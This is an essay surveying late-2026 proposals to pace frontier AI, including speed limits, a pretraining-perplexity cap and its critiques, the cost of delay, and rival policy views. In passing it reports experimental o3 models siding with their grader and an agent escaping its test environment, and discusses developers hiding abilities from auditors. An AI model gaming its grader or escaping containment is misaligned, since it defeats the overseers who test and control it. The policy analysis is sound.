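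In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. The five principles he lists are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) makes a similar objection to the slowdown itself. This objection is strongest if American companies slow down without the third step. Amodei responds that the United States should keep export controls on chips while it negotiates, which protects the American lead but gives China a reason to distrust the offer.

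### A limit on capability itself

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that human control over the future is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

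They suggest perplexity as a measure of capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over all the tokens is the loss, L, and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave a probability of 1/8 to each of eight tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no company could go below for the time being.

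The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The limits he proposed would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although he said this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The measure's advantages are that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that a developer can calculate it right after pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent.

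That early timing is also its main weakness. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

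A cap on pretraining would therefore give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns. This could make alignment worse, since reinforcement learning made experimental versions of o3 more inclined to side with their grader. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models of that kind improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once companies could improve their models only through the later stages and put all their effort there.

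Forecasters at the AI Futures Project worry less about the exact percentage than about where the remaining progress might lead. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems despite the cap.

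Companies could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without removing much of its ability. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, because ln 0 is minus infinity, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one could be enough. If a model gave one token in 100 a probability half a billion times too low, its perplexity would rise from 8 to about 9.8, and it might lose very little useful ability. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and train a model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden.

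Another problem is what they call an overhang. While the cap holds, researchers keep discovering better algorithms that nobody may use in a large training run. If a company breaks the agreement or the cap is relaxed, developers can apply them all at once. They would then face a large jump between models, where lessons from the previous generation are least reliable. Larsen and colleagues would also limit progress in pretraining algorithms. They still favour the cap as it stands, because a later burst would make it a net loss only if the burst did more harm than the delay did good, and governments or companies might lift the cap gradually or never.

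*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do explain why the rules should be shared. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". A company that expects to lose ground by pausing alone has a reason to pause less often.

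### The price of delay

Slower development also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths, or roughly 0.07% of everyone alive. Counting only the lives of people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate would probably think a well-used year could do that. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.05% would have to reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk would not lower it by enough.

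Slowing the frontier may sacrifice less, because many benefits don't depend on stronger models. Amodei himself notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through US or European regulation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also emphasises the delays that come after a discovery, and urges people to ask how to make drug testing faster instead of treating slow trials as the end of the discussion. If trials are what holds medicine back, reforming them could save lives during a slowdown, using existing models. A slowdown would sacrifice more in fields such as mathematics, where a result is useful as soon as somebody has checked it.

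### Attention, institutions and self-interest

Some critics think the debate about the path to stronger AI gets in the way of better policy. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, as they seem to have done about once a year since the 2023 letter. Sinha argues that talk of superintelligent entities misdirects the public's concern and distorts its understanding of the technology. Brookings argued in July 2025 that researchers and policymakers with limited resources should spend most of them on more urgent harms.

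Legislatures have limited time, so this is a serious objection to any trajectory measure that displaces a measure against a harm people already suffer. It is much weaker against measures that serve both purposes. An incident report can protect the owner of a hacked database and warn researchers about a fault in the next model. Brookings also acknowledges that work on today's misalignment may provide clues to the more distant problem. A ceiling on perplexity, by contrast, does nothing for someone wrongly denied a loan by an AI system, and its supporters shouldn't present it as a complete AI policy.

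Ball is more concerned about who defines the problem. He argues that the industry has exploited a culture with few resources for criticising technologists, and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. His point applies to the November proposals, in which companies chose the danger, the measure and the first published scores. His argument is a strong reason to give outsiders the data and the authority to set limits, rather than to abandon limits altogether.

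The companies also stand to gain from limits on AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the rules. A speed limit would tend to keep the companies in their present order, whereas a shared ceiling would let the others catch up with the leader. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit, while OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, had a commercial reason to prefer a ceiling. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they think the companies could hold safety talks under a suitable structure. A government that wanted pacing without a cartel could set the limits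 itself and let the companies advise.

Kapoor and colleagues offer the most developed alternative. They take AI's potential seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast society changes will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that everything depends on capability, and so focus on slowing capability growth. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

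Unlike a limit on training, resilience helps whichever model does the damage, including a downloaded one that nobody can recall. It could also make an accumulation of smaller disruptions easier to survive. It would protect people much less from a superintelligence that could outwit the institutions defending them, and the disagreement here is about how soon such a system could exist. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI can't yet do open-ended research, citing an experiment in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that frontier agents had written. If AI still can't do it years from now, institutions will have had time to adapt. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can also give institutions valuable time, so a government could follow their advice and still want a limit in case they are wrong.

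### Two opposite errors

People who confuse direct risk with trajectory risk may wrongly relax because today's model is safe. In July 2025, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work on aligning superintelligence. Its description of agents may have been fair at the time, but only fifteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with AI as the likely main cause.

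This error is more serious because laws take time. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and a new generation of models arrives every six months. In the tripling example, a legislature that started work at the fourth generation, when the risk was 0.27%, would finish as the eighth arrived, when the risk was nearly 22%. To finish in time, it would have to start while the current models still looked safe, and accept that the danger might never come. Measures such as inspectors and reporting duties suit this situation because they cost fairly little if the danger turns out to be small.

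The opposite error is to treat a current model as an existential danger because a later one may be. Someone who thought Hubinger's figure was about the chatbot on their phone might demand that the company withdraw it. That could deprive millions of people of a useful product while the company kept using a stronger model to build the next one. A regulator that assigned its limited staff to such a withdrawal would have fewer people to send into the laboratories.

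A false alarm also makes later warnings less believable. The 2023 letter used GPT-4 as its threshold. Its signatories feared the systems that would come after, but because GPT-4 did not end civilisation, the letter is easy to remember as a failed prediction. If politicians tell voters that the models of 2026 are about to kill them and this doesn't happen, those voters will have a good reason to ignore the next warning, even if it is about a model that could kill them.
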